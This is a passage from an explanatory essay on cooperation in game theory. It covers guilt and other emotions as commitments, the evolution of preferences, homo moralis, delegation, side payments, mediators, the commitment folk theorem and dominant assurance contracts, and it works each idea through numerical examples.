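A feeling such as guilt changes what a person wants at the moment of choice, so she does not have to pretend to want something else. In the first section, guilt equivalent to a loss of 2 gave Row the preferences of the assurance game, but weaker guilt can do the same. If guilt reduces the value she places on defecting against a cooperator by *g*, the 3 in the prisoner's dilemma table becomes 3 − *g*. This is less than the 2 she gets by cooperating when *g* is greater than 1. When *g* is between 1 and 2, she ranks the outcomes as in Sen's version of the game.

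Stronger guilt also makes her more willing to cooperate when she is unsure what Column will do. If she thinks Column will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* to her and defecting is worth *p*(3 − *g*) + (1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is greater than 1/*g*. If *g* is 2, she must think Column is more likely than not to cooperate, while if *g* is 4, a probability just over one quarter is enough. Her material payoff is still 0 whenever she cooperates and Column defects.

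The economist Robert Frank argued that a self-interested person might want to have feelings such as guilt. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) models tastes that help people bind themselves to do something that will later seem unattractive. A blush can give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage in a venture that depends on trust. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts one of Frank's examples, in which two friends think of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the accounts, and each could easily cheat the other. If each can tell that the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can go ahead.

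Frank extended the argument to other emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Guilt can supply the promise, and anger the threat, that Row needed in the version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection has a payoff of −1. Row will reward cooperation if her guilt at defecting would exceed 1, and she will answer defection with defection if her anger makes retaliating worth more than 1 to her. If Column knows both facts about her, Column will cooperate.

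### How often others must recognise guilt

None of this helps Row if Column cannot tell what she is like. Suppose that almost everyone in a population is prone to guilt, and that these people cooperate with everyone except those they recognise as guiltless. They recognise a guiltless person with probability *d*, and they never mistake one another for guiltless. A rare guiltless entrant gets 3 from partners who fail to recognise him and 1 from partners who succeed:

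3(1 − *d*) + *d* = 3 − 2*d*

Guilt-prone people nearly always meet each other and get 2. The entrant gets less than 2 only if *d* is greater than one half, so guilt survives only if people recognise the guiltless more often than not. Gauthier's recognition condition gives the same result when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, with *p* equal to 1 and *q* equal to 1 − *d*.

The requirement becomes stricter as guiltless people become more common. If they make up a share *s* of the population, guilt-prone people average 2(1 − *s*) + *ds* and guiltless people average (1 − *s*)(3 − 2*d*) + *s*. The guilt-prone do better only if

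*s* < (2*d* − 1)/*d*

If people recognise the guiltless six times in ten, feeling guilt is an advantage only while fewer than a third of the population are guiltless. If they recognise them eight times in ten, that limit rises to three quarters. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested how well strangers can predict each other's choices (see the section on laboratory experiments).

### The evolution of visible preferences

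The calculation about guilt is an example of what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces the idea further back, to papers including Gary Becker's in 1976 and Frank's in 1987. A typical model pairs up members of a large population to play a game. Each pair reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is best by her own preferences, given the other's choice. These choices determine the players' material payoffs, and preferences whose holders earn more become more common through inheritance or imitation. Selection is indirect because preferences spread or die out according to payoffs that the players may not be trying to maximize.

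If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, guilt should spread in the prisoner's dilemma as long as guilt-prone people expect each other to cooperate. A guilt-prone person who meets a guiltless one defects and gets 1, as a guiltless person would. Two guilt-prone people are playing an assurance game. They can cooperate and get 2 each, but if they expect each other to defect, they do no better than guiltless people. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) stresses that real groups find it hard to coordinate in assurance games, even after they have found a solution to a prisoner's dilemma that all of them want to carry out.

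A visible preference can also benefit the person who holds it without being cooperative. Suppose two sellers each decide how much to produce, and each unit earns a profit of 30 minus their total output. If both care only about profit, each produces 10 and earns 100. Now suppose one seller values each sale at 6 more than the profit on it. Her rival sees this, expects her to produce more, and cuts his output to 8. She produces 14 and earns 112, while he earns 64. If both sellers have this preference, each produces 12 and earns 72.

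| Material payoffs | Rival cares only about profit | Rival loves selling |
|---|---|---|
| Seller cares only about profit | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| Seller loves selling | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

A seller who loves selling earns more than she would without that taste, whatever her rival's preferences. The taste therefore spreads until all sellers have it, and they are all poorer than if none did. In this example, the adopted preferences create a prisoner's dilemma.

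Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of preferences, some degree of distortion benefits the player who has it, and selection for higher payoffs does not eliminate it. In the sellers' example, a distortion can help because profit changes very little near its maximum. A seller who produces slightly too much loses almost nothing, but she gains noticeably when her rival cuts back in response. If she values each sale at 1 more than the profit on it and he can see this, she earns about 3 more. If he cannot see it and goes on producing 10, she loses 0.25. Heifetz and colleagues also showed that payoff-maximizing preferences need not prevail when people observe preferences imperfectly.

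Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reached a more optimistic conclusion by letting any preferences enter the population, instead of one family of distortions. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains that stable behaviour must then be efficient, because a "secret handshake" can undermine any inefficient population. Suppose newcomers arrive among the sellers who earn 72. They treat the existing sellers as those sellers treat each other, but when two newcomers meet, they recognise each other, and each produces only 7.5 and earns 112.5. The newcomers never earn less than the existing sellers and sometimes earn more, so they spread.

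*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* also shows that other-regarding preferences are no longer the only stable outcome if players can commit to a fixed act regardless of what they believe about the other player. According to *Equilibrium selection and the dynamic evolution of preferences*, it is also indeterminate whether stable outcomes are efficient in a model that follows the population over time, unless the model specifies which equilibrium players reach.

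The handshake also requires reliable recognition. Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can destabilise an inefficient equilibrium if it fully reveals the other player's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that the equilibrium remains stable if it is strict and the signal is almost uninformative, however often players receive it. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is strict because anyone who departs from it loses. Newcomers who cooperate only when they are certain they have met each other lose nothing. But if they are rare and their signal is unreliable, most of the people they take for fellow newcomers will be defectors, and each such mistake lowers their payoff by 1.

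### Homo moralis and who meets whom

If nobody can see anyone's preferences and partners meet at random, *d* is 0 and the guiltless entrant gets 3. Ely and Yilankaya, and separately Ok and Vega-Redondo, studied this case in 2001. In their models, selection favours behaviour that is an equilibrium in material payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so a hidden conscience only reduces its holder's material payoff.

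The result changes when people are more likely to meet others like themselves. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) keeps preferences hidden but drops the assumption that people meet at random. It measures this tendency with an index of assortativity, *σ*, which is the probability that a member of a type meets another member minus the probability that a non-member meets one, as the type becomes very rare. The index is 0 when people meet at random and 1 when they meet only their own type.

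The preferences that do best in their model combine self-interest with a question like Kant's, about what would happen if everybody did the same. Write *π*(*x*, *y*) for the material payoff from doing *x* when the other player does *y*. A person whom Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* maximizes

(1 − *κ*) *π*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* *π*(*x*, *x*)

where *κ*, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. With *κ* at 0 she is purely self-interested. With *κ* at 1 she does whatever would be best if both players did it.

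In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, she values cooperating at 2. Defecting would get her 3, but only 1 if both players defected, so she values it at 3(1 − *κ*) + *κ*, or 3 − 2*κ*. If the other player defects, she values cooperating at 2*κ* and defecting at 1. In both cases she cooperates if *κ* is greater than one half, so unlike a guilt-prone person she doesn't need to know what the other player will do.

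Alger and Weibull's main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity. A rare selfish type entering a population of cooperators meets his own type with probability *σ* and gets 1, and otherwise meets a cooperator and gets 3, so his average payoff is 3 − 2*σ*. If *κ* equals *σ*, this is the value *homo moralis* puts on defecting. She chooses an action only if no other would give a rare newcomer a higher payoff, so a newcomer can at best match her. The newcomer's payoff has the same form as 3 − 2*d*, so meeting one's own type more than half the time protects cooperation just as well as having others recognise one's type more than half the time.

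With other payoffs, people may cooperate only some of the time. Alger and Weibull give a prisoner's dilemma that pays 7 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating alone. *Homo moralis* always defects if *κ* is at most one quarter and always cooperates if it is at least two thirds. Between those values, she cooperates with a probability that rises with *κ*, reaching two thirds when *κ* is one half.

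The size of *σ* depends on how preferences pass from one person to another. Suppose each child takes its preferences from one of its two parents, chosen at random. If one sibling has a rare preference, the other took after the same parent with probability one half, so *σ* is one half, exactly the threshold for cooperation with the payoffs used here. If each child takes after a parent only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise copies a random member of society, *σ* falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, and selection favours defection between siblings. Geography, schools, religion and shared values can also bring similar people together.

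The theorem reveals more about behaviour than about motives, because people with other preferences who act as *homo moralis* does earn the same, and nothing in the model eliminates them. When one person's payoff does not depend on what the other does, self-interest does as well as any degree of morality. Alger and Weibull note that *homo moralis* gives money away in dictator games, where one player decides how to divide a sum, and that laboratory participants do so too. But an altruist would also be expected to give generously, so this is weak evidence for the particular motive of *homo moralis*.

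Alger and Weibull take *σ* as given, but people often choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* treats the indirect evolutionary approach as incomplete without partner choice, and develops a model in which preferences affect both whom people pair up with and what they do afterwards. The preferences that prevail favour one's own type and lead to efficient play, because together these traits make similar people seek each other out. When people cannot see each other's preferences, only a stronger attachment to one's own type, which the paper calls parochialism, makes them sort themselves by type.

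### Hiring an agent with other preferences

Someone who cannot change her own preferences may be able to hire a person who has different ones, or who will adopt them if paid to. Economists call this strategic delegation. Fershtman and Judd (1987) analysed owners of competing firms who reward their managers partly for profit and partly for sales. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, owners pay extra for sales. In the example of the two sellers, an owner who cares only about profit can make her manager act as if he loved selling by paying him a bonus of 6 per unit, and she can lower his basic salary to offset the cost. A bonus of 6 is each owner's best reply to a bonus of 6 from the other, so both pay it and earn 72 each. When firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, owners instead discourage sales, which keeps prices higher and benefits both.

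In the prisoner's dilemma, Row and Column could each hire an agent who forfeits 2 if he defects against a cooperator. Like the court's fine in the first section, this puts the agents in an assurance game, where they can reach mutual cooperation.

Delegation loses this power when the contracts are secret, a problem Katz examined in 1991. Column's agent cannot respond to terms he has not seen, so Row gains by privately instructing her agent to defect. Column can work this out and will do the same, which returns them to mutual defection.

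Secrecy has the opposite effect in the case of the two owners, raising their profits. If the rival firm produces 12 regardless, an owner gains by secretly cancelling her manager's bonus, because he then produces 9 and she earns 81 instead of 72. Once both owners reason this way, they both cancel the bonuses and each earns 100. Secret contracts return the players to the game they would have played without agents, and whether this helps them depends on whether the visible contracts had raised or lowered their payoffs.

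### Mimicry

Where people rely on signs such as blushing, the most profitable type is a guiltless person who can fake those signs, because he would get 3 from every guilt-prone partner. Biologists call a trait a "green beard" if it combines a visible marker with a tendency to help others who have the marker. Such traits are vulnerable to individuals who have the marker but don't help others who have it.

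Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, defends Frank's account against this problem. On his view, a social emotion causes both cooperative behaviour and its outward sign, so a person cannot lose the behaviour and keep the sign. This defence depends on the causal link, because mimics would spread if a mutation or some practice could produce the sign without the emotion.

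Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals can place no burden on the sender, even when the parties' interests conflict. This contradicts a common view among biologists that signals stay honest because they are burdensome to send. A penalty for lying can be enough, and honest signallers never incur it. In the guilt example, a mimic whom nobody recognises gains 1 over an honest cooperator, so an expected penalty of more than 1 for faking would deter him. A community might impose such a penalty by shunning known cheats, but this relies on later dealings, which the one-off prisoner's dilemma leaves out.

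### Whether people can choose their preferences

MacIntosh's argument requires people to change what they want when the change would serve their present wants, and he doubts that they have such direct control over their desires. He also raises a puzzle about what they would gain. If someone who wants money stops wanting it because this will make her rich, she will no longer want the money by the time she gets it.

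Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish between preference changes that come from learning about the world and more fundamental ones. Someone who learns that honest partners earn more may come to prefer honesty as a means of earning, but that preference disappears when cheating would earn more. A preference is useful as a commitment only if it persists when the reason for acquiring it is gone. The publisher's description of Frank's *Passions within Reason* compares the problem to trying to be spontaneous on purpose. In many situations, consciously pursuing one's own interest prevents one from achieving it.

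The evolutionary models avoid this difficulty because nobody in them chooses a preference. They show which preferences would last in a population, but offer little help to someone who needs to acquire one quickly, such as the person offered $10,000, who has one day to stop wanting $100. Upbringing and habit are slower but more plausible means. Parents and schools, for example, have years to teach a child to dislike cheating. These means can also change many people at once, and *Psychology for Cooperators* points out that a cooperative psychology can benefit each person more as more people share it. Sen's advice that people should encourage such preferences in each other is therefore less vulnerable to MacIntosh's objection than advice to change alone would be.

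## The theory of binding contracts and mediators

A contract can make people cooperate without changing what they want, usually by attaching a payment to what they do. The payment can be a fine for defecting, like the one in the first section, or a reward that players promise each other for cooperating. Economists call such transfers side payments.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains Column 1 whatever Row does. Suppose Row makes an enforceable promise to pay him 1.5 if he cooperates. If she cooperates, he now gets 3.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If she defects, he gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating has become his dominant strategy, and any promise above 1 would have the same effect. If Column promises Row 1.5 in return, the game becomes:

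| Each promises 1.5 | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Both cooperate, the two payments cancel out, and each ends up with 2.

### Promises made separately

Row and Column may not want to make these promises. If Column has promised 1.5, Row does better by promising only 1.1, because he still cooperates and she gets 2 + 1.5 − 1.1 = 2.4. Column has the same reason to lower his promise. They can stop at promises of exactly 1. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives this example with 2 subtracted from every payoff. With these promises, each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

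In some other prisoner's dilemmas, separate promises fail altogether. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) considers two people who can each pay 5 to provide a unit of a public good. The first unit is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth 3.

| Public good | Column contributes | Column keeps his money |
|---|---|---|
| Row contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Row keeps her money | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

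Each player gains 2 by not contributing when the other contributes, so each must promise the other at least 2 for contributing to make mutual contribution an equilibrium. Suppose Column promises 2, but Row promises him 2.1 if they both contribute and 1.1 if he contributes alone. Column now does better by contributing whatever Row does. Row gets 2 + 2 − 2.1 = 1.9 if she contributes too, and 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 if she doesn't. She therefore keeps her money, and Column ends up with 0.1.

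Column cannot protect himself by making a different promise, because Row can promise to hand back whatever he pays her, plus 1.1 if he contributes alone, and she will again get 2.9. He can do the same to her, so each can get 2.9 against any fixed promise by the other. Mutual contribution is worth only 4 in total, less than the 5.8 needed to give both players that much, so no fixed pair of promises can sustain it.

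The same manoeuvre would get Row only 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 in the running prisoner's dilemma, so promises of 1 can survive there. The manoeuvre benefits a player when defecting gains that player more against a cooperator than against a defector. Jackson and Wilkie's result rules out cooperation through unilateral side payments in the prisoner's dilemma only for some payoffs, although *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it without that qualification.

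Side payments can even worsen the outcome of a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers, Row and Column, head towards each other. If Row swerves and Column goes straight, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If she goes straight and he swerves, she gets 2 and he gets 0. Both get 0 if they both swerve, and −10 if they crash. Row can promise to pay Column 20 if she swerves and he goes straight. This makes going straight her dominant strategy, so he swerves. Her payoff rises from 1 to 2, but their combined payoff falls from 3 to 2. Row never has to pay the 20. Her promise works like the bet that Schelling's house buyer placed against himself.

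Promises fail in these examples because each player designs them to steer the other's behaviour to her own advantage. This happens even though everyone has full information and every promise is binding and free to make. Jackson and Wilkie conclude that where separate promises fail, we should expect other institutions to emerge, such as limits on what people can promise and third parties who hold both sides to an agreement.

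### Restricting promises and requiring consent

The economist Hal Varian's compensation mechanism (1994) is an alternative that restricts what players can promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player names an amount to pay the other for cooperating, and then both choose whether to cooperate. In the public-good example, Row can no longer offer one amount for contributing jointly and another for contributing alone.

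If both offer 2, they can both contribute in equilibrium. If Row cuts her offer to 1.1, the resulting game has an equilibrium in which she contributes alone and gets 1, which makes the cut a mistake. But it also has one in which Column contributes alone and Row gets 2.9. The mechanism therefore works only if Row expects the first equilibrium. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) also note a result by Ziss that in certain prisoner's dilemmas the efficient outcome is not an equilibrium of the mechanism.

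Another remedy is to let either player cancel the whole arrangement. Geffner and colleagues analyse a procedure in which the players make promises and then vote on them. If anyone votes against them, all the promises lapse and the players play the original game. In the public-good example, the players can plan to accept promises of 2 each and reject anything else. If Row substitutes her more selfish promise, they both reject it, nobody contributes, and she gets 0 instead of 2.

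Row might doubt that Column would reject her terms, since he gets 0.1 under them and 0 if they are rejected. Rejection is still an equilibrium, because if each player expects the other to vote against the terms, neither can change the outcome by voting for them. Geffner and colleagues show that the procedure can support any division of the largest possible total payoff, provided every player does better than in some equilibrium of the original game.

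However, they consider a power to void other people's binding contracts unrealistic, and propose having players make promises in small steps instead. In each round, players can add promises only up to a fixed cap, and the process stops as soon as anyone refuses to continue. In their example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0, and this is the only equilibrium. If both choose B, Row gets 10 and Column gets −3. If they choose differently, each gets −2.

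Row could make it an equilibrium for both to choose B by promising Column just 1, but that would raise his payoff there only to −2, leaving him worse off than he was originally. With a cap of 1 per round, Row can instead promise him 1 in each of six rounds, so that choosing B gives her 4 and him 3. If either departs from this plan, they stop and both choose A. No single round of promises can persuade a player to abandon this punishment, because the player would lose 2 by doing so and nobody can promise more than 1 at a time. Schelling's alternating donations to the Red Cross also limited what each person risked at any step, but here the instalments are binding.

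Small steps achieve nearly everything the vote does, apart from some degenerate cases. In both procedures, the good outcome is one of several equilibria.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that follows a published plan when acting for whoever delegates to it. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). Tewolde and colleagues compare a mediator to a navigation system that routes the drivers who choose to follow it, while other drivers choose their own routes.

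A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then becomes a third option.

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by delegating, 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. This equilibrium is also "strong" in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense, which means no group of players can all gain by changing their choices together. Row and Column cannot both get more than 2, because no outcome gives them more than 4 in total.

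Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if Column defects, Row gets 1 whether she delegates or defects. But delegating never gives her less than defecting would, whereas a player who cooperates alone in the assurance game gets 0. A player who trusts the mediator therefore has no reason to defect, even if she has little confidence in the other player.

A mediator requires no payments, which is useful when people cannot transfer what they value. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item to which someone is emotionally attached, which would not have similar value to a recipient. A mediator also does not have to find out what delegating players did, since it acted for them, but the players must trust it to follow its published plan.

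Tewolde and colleagues state a general result for both mediators and contracts. If all players prefer some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then they can reach its payoffs in an equilibrium of a larger game, in which they first propose and vote on a mediator or contract. The proof has them return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from the plan. (Tests of both arrangements with language models come in a later section.)

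### The commitment folk theorem

Players can also make their commitments depend on each other's without a central mediator, but the commitments can then contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's act and the other commits to doing the opposite of what the first does, no pair of acts fits both commitments.

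Kalai and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting act. They define a commitment device by a rule that specifies an act for every device the other player might choose. Once both players choose their devices, each rule yields exactly one act. Under this definition, an advertisement is acceptable if it sets a definite price in response to every advertisement the competitor might post.

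In their main example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate. If one spouse then switches to any other option, the other's lawyer becomes aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer produces the same payoffs as delegating to the mediator above.

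Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary. Each player must be able to choose any act in the original game without committing, and the other player's device must not be able to respond to which act she chose. Without this requirement, a designer could get cooperation by offering each player a single device that always cooperates. The requirement also means that every equilibrium gives each player at least 1, because either player can secure that much by defecting without committing.

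They prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many acts, some set of voluntary devices can produce every payoff pair that meets two conditions. Some lottery over the game's outcomes must produce the pair, and each player must get at least as much as she could guarantee herself in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs fill the area with corners at (1, 1), (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5), which includes mutual cooperation, mutual defection and some very unequal bargains. The name "folk theorem" comes from a similar result about repeated games, which have the same range of equilibrium payoffs, but here the players meet only once.

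In the proof, each device has three parts: a proposed lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback act. If the players propose the same lottery, the devices add their two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to draw an outcome from that lottery. If the proposals differ, each player's fallback act takes effect.

Suppose Row and Column both propose mutual cooperation with probability 0.75 and Row defecting alone with probability 0.25. Row's expected payoff is then 2.25 and Column's is 1.5. To draw the outcome, each submits a number between 0 and 1, and they both cooperate if the remainder, the fractional part of the sum, is below 0.75. If Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so both cooperate. Neither player can bias the draw if the other's number is random, because the remainder is then equally likely to fall anywhere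 between 0 and 1.

Each player chooses a fallback that limits the other's payoff as much as possible, which in this game means defecting. Column therefore gets at most 1 if he proposes a different lottery or stays out. In games where the harshest punishment must be unpredictable, players choose their fallback at random before submitting the device.

Shared lotteries help when any single outcome favours one side. Kalai and colleagues describe two parents who both want custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both insist or both yield, each gets 0. The parents could sign a contract under which each submits a sealed envelope containing a 1 or a 2. One parent gets custody if the numbers match and the other if they differ. Either parent can guarantee both of them an expected payoff of 2.5 by choosing 1 or 2 with equal probability,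 so they don't need an outsider to toss a coin.

### Agreeing on terms and enforcing them

The folk theorem shows that good agreements are possible, but not that people will reach them. If Column stays out and defects, no device can get Row a payoff above 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. *Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018), a preliminary paper, claims to prove that a suitable protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, and contrasts this with the folk theorem.

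Players who want an agreement must still choose the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and seller at an estate agent's office that stocks many contracts, where a sale takes effect only if both sign the same one. The two are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but a non-binding conversation should usually be enough. Conversation may not settle who gets the better terms, though, because Row prefers the agreement that gives her 2.5 and Column prefers the one that gives him 2.5. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default in advance, such as an equal split of the gain.

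Enforcement also depends on what outsiders can observe. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court can see every act. Suppose the court always recognises cooperation but detects a defection only with probability *v*. If Row promises Column a payment of *t* for cooperating, Column collects it for certain if he cooperates and with probability 1 − *v* if he defects. Cooperating therefore increases his expected payment by *vt*, which must exceed the 1 he gains by defecting. The promised payment must be greater than 4 if the court detects one defection in four, and no payment is large enough if it detects none.

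Devices that respond to each other must also be able to identify each other. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that players may have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Paper contracts avoid this difficulty when both parties sign the same text. A section below covers programs that read each other's code.

### Private information

The models so far assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. When people have private information, they can sometimes communicate it through their commitments. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and two people must meet there to dig it up. Each lives in one of the places and knows only whether the treasure is there. If they cannot communicate, they can find it at most two thirds of the time.

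Suppose each person now has two devices. The stubborn device sends its owner home whatever the other person chose. The flexible device sends its owner to the other person's home if that person chose the stubborn device, and to the third place otherwise. If each person chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet where the treasure is.

This works because both want the same thing. If their interests conflict, they may gain by misrepresenting what they know. Françoise Forges extended the folk theorem to such cases in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). The payoffs that players can reach must also be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody gains by acting as if they had different information.

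A variation on Schelling's house sale shows how this condition can prevent a beneficial deal. Suppose the house is worth $10,000 to the seller and either $20,000 or $14,000 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. To be certain of a sale, the seller can charge no more than $14,000, because a buyer with the higher value could claim to have the lower one. She would then gain at most $4,000. If she asks for $20,000, she gains $10,000 half the time, or $5,000 on average. She therefore prefers the higher price, and the house goes unsold half the time even though the buyer values it more than she does.

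The buyer might be able to prove his value, but he has no reason to do so if the seller will then charge him all of it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) introduces devices that reveal private information only under specified conditions. The buyer could commit to revealing his value only to a seller who has bound herself to leave him a quarter of the gain. She would charge $17,500 or $13,000, depending on his value, and the house would always sell. Her average gain would rise to $5,250, and the buyer would also gain at either value.

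DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for such devices to achieve ex post efficiency. An outcome is ex post efficient if no alternative would be better for everyone, judged with all private information known. The players do not need a mediator, but they must be able to prove what they reveal, because the original problem remains if, for example, a buyer can only state his value.

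Disclosure can also be risky when the information is for sale. A buyer wants to inspect it before paying, but once he has seen it, he no longer needs to pay. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) analyse a buyer who can commit to forgetting what he saw if he declines to buy. People cannot reliably forget on purpose, but a program running in sealed hardware could inspect the information and delete it if there is no deal. The commitment is only as reliable as the hardware, and researchers have demonstrated attacks that extract data from such systems.

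## The theory of assurance contracts

An assurance contract binds the people who pledge only if enough of them do so. Economists have studied these contracts mainly as a way to pay for public goods such as dikes, which benefit everyone nearby whether or not they contribute. Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no decentralised system of prices could supply such goods efficiently, because it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much he wants them. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) presents one form of assurance contract as a challenge to that conclusion.

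### Two reasons not to pay

Suppose a footbridge costs 80 and would be worth 15 to each of ten neighbours. An organiser asks each of them for 10, so eight payments are enough. If she gives no refunds, a neighbour has two reasons to hesitate. If he pays and fewer than seven others do, he loses 10 and gets no bridge. If at least eight others pay, he could have had the bridge for nothing.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates these fears by imagining people who would never knowingly free ride. They all contribute if each expects the others to, but nobody contributes if each expects the others not to, because even these people don't want to waste their effort on a project that will fail.

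An assurance contract removes the fear that a contribution will be wasted, because the organiser collects 10 from each person who pledged only if at least eight people pledge. The table shows a neighbour's net gain according to how many of the other nine pledge. It includes a contract with a bonus, which is explained below.

| Eight pledges required | 0 to 6 others pledge | Exactly 7 others pledge | 8 or 9 others pledge |
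|---|---|---|---|
| He pays, with no refund | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| He pledges, with a refund | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| He pledges, with a refund and a bonus of 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| He stays out | 0 | 0 | 15 |

If exactly seven others pledge, he is pivotal, meaning that his choice decides whether the bridge gets built. With a refund but no bonus, this is the only case in which pledging makes him better off. If eight or nine others pledge, he gains 10 by staying out, as he would without refunds.

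### Choosing the threshold

The organiser can stop free riding by requiring all ten pledges. If all ten neighbours pledge, she collects 100 and has 20 left after paying for the bridge. A neighbour who pledges gets 5 if everyone else does and 0 otherwise, while one who stays out always gets 0. Pledging is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than staying out and sometimes better.

Even so, nobody pledging is also an equilibrium, because one pledge on its own changes nothing. The same is true of any combination in which eight or fewer people pledge. There are 1,014 equilibria in all, and the bridge gets built in only one of them. (Tabarrok's formula for counting them would give 1,024, because it includes the ten cases in which exactly nine people pledge. These are not equilibria, since the tenth person would gain 5 by joining.)

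If pledging takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, there are only two equilibria: everyone pledges or nobody does. Suppose the walk lowers a neighbour's payoff by 0.5. He should then go only if he thinks the chance that all nine others will go is more than one in ten. If they decide independently, each must be at least 77 per cent likely to go. In a group of a hundred where everyone must pledge, the figure is nearly 98 per cent.

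If the organiser requires only eight pledges, one person's refusal no longer stops the project, but neighbours can free ride again. When nine people pledge, any one of them could withdraw and get 15 instead of 5. In equilibrium, therefore, the bridge gets built only with exactly eight pledgers. There are 45 ways to choose the eight, and each neighbour would rather be one of the two who don't pay.

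Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, compared games of this kind with and without refunds. They found that the efficient number of contributors is an equilibrium under both rules. In pure strategies, where nobody chooses at random, every equilibrium without refunds is also an equilibrium with them, and refunds add others. The footbridge example has 46 equilibria without refunds, and the bridge gets built in 45 of them. Refunds add 847 in which it doesn't get built, because people who have pledged to a failing project no longer have a reason to withdraw.

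Refunds can still help. Suppose the neighbours cannot agree on which eight should pledge, so each pledges with the same probability. With refunds, there is an equilibrium in which that probability is about 0.63 and the bridge gets built 22 per cent of the time. Without refunds, a neighbour would spend 10 to gain 15 only if his payment had at least a two in three chance of deciding whether the bridge gets built. That chance is at most 31 per cent when everyone pays with the same probability, so nobody pays.

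Palfrey and Rosenthal found that equilibria with random choices "disappear" as the group grows large. If a hundred neighbours need eighty pledges, with refunds and the same values and payments, each neighbour pledges with probability 0.58 in the corresponding equilibrium, and the contract succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts.

### Paying people when the contract fails

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus, which the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the threshold is missed. Suppose the bonus is 1 and all ten pledges are required. A neighbour who pledges now gets 5 if the others all pledge and 1 if they don't, while staying out still gets him 0. Pledging is strictly dominant, so everyone pledges and the bridge gets built. Tabarrok concludes from this argument, in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), that private organisers might be able to produce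 bridges, harbours and canals, though fleets and armies may need different institutions.

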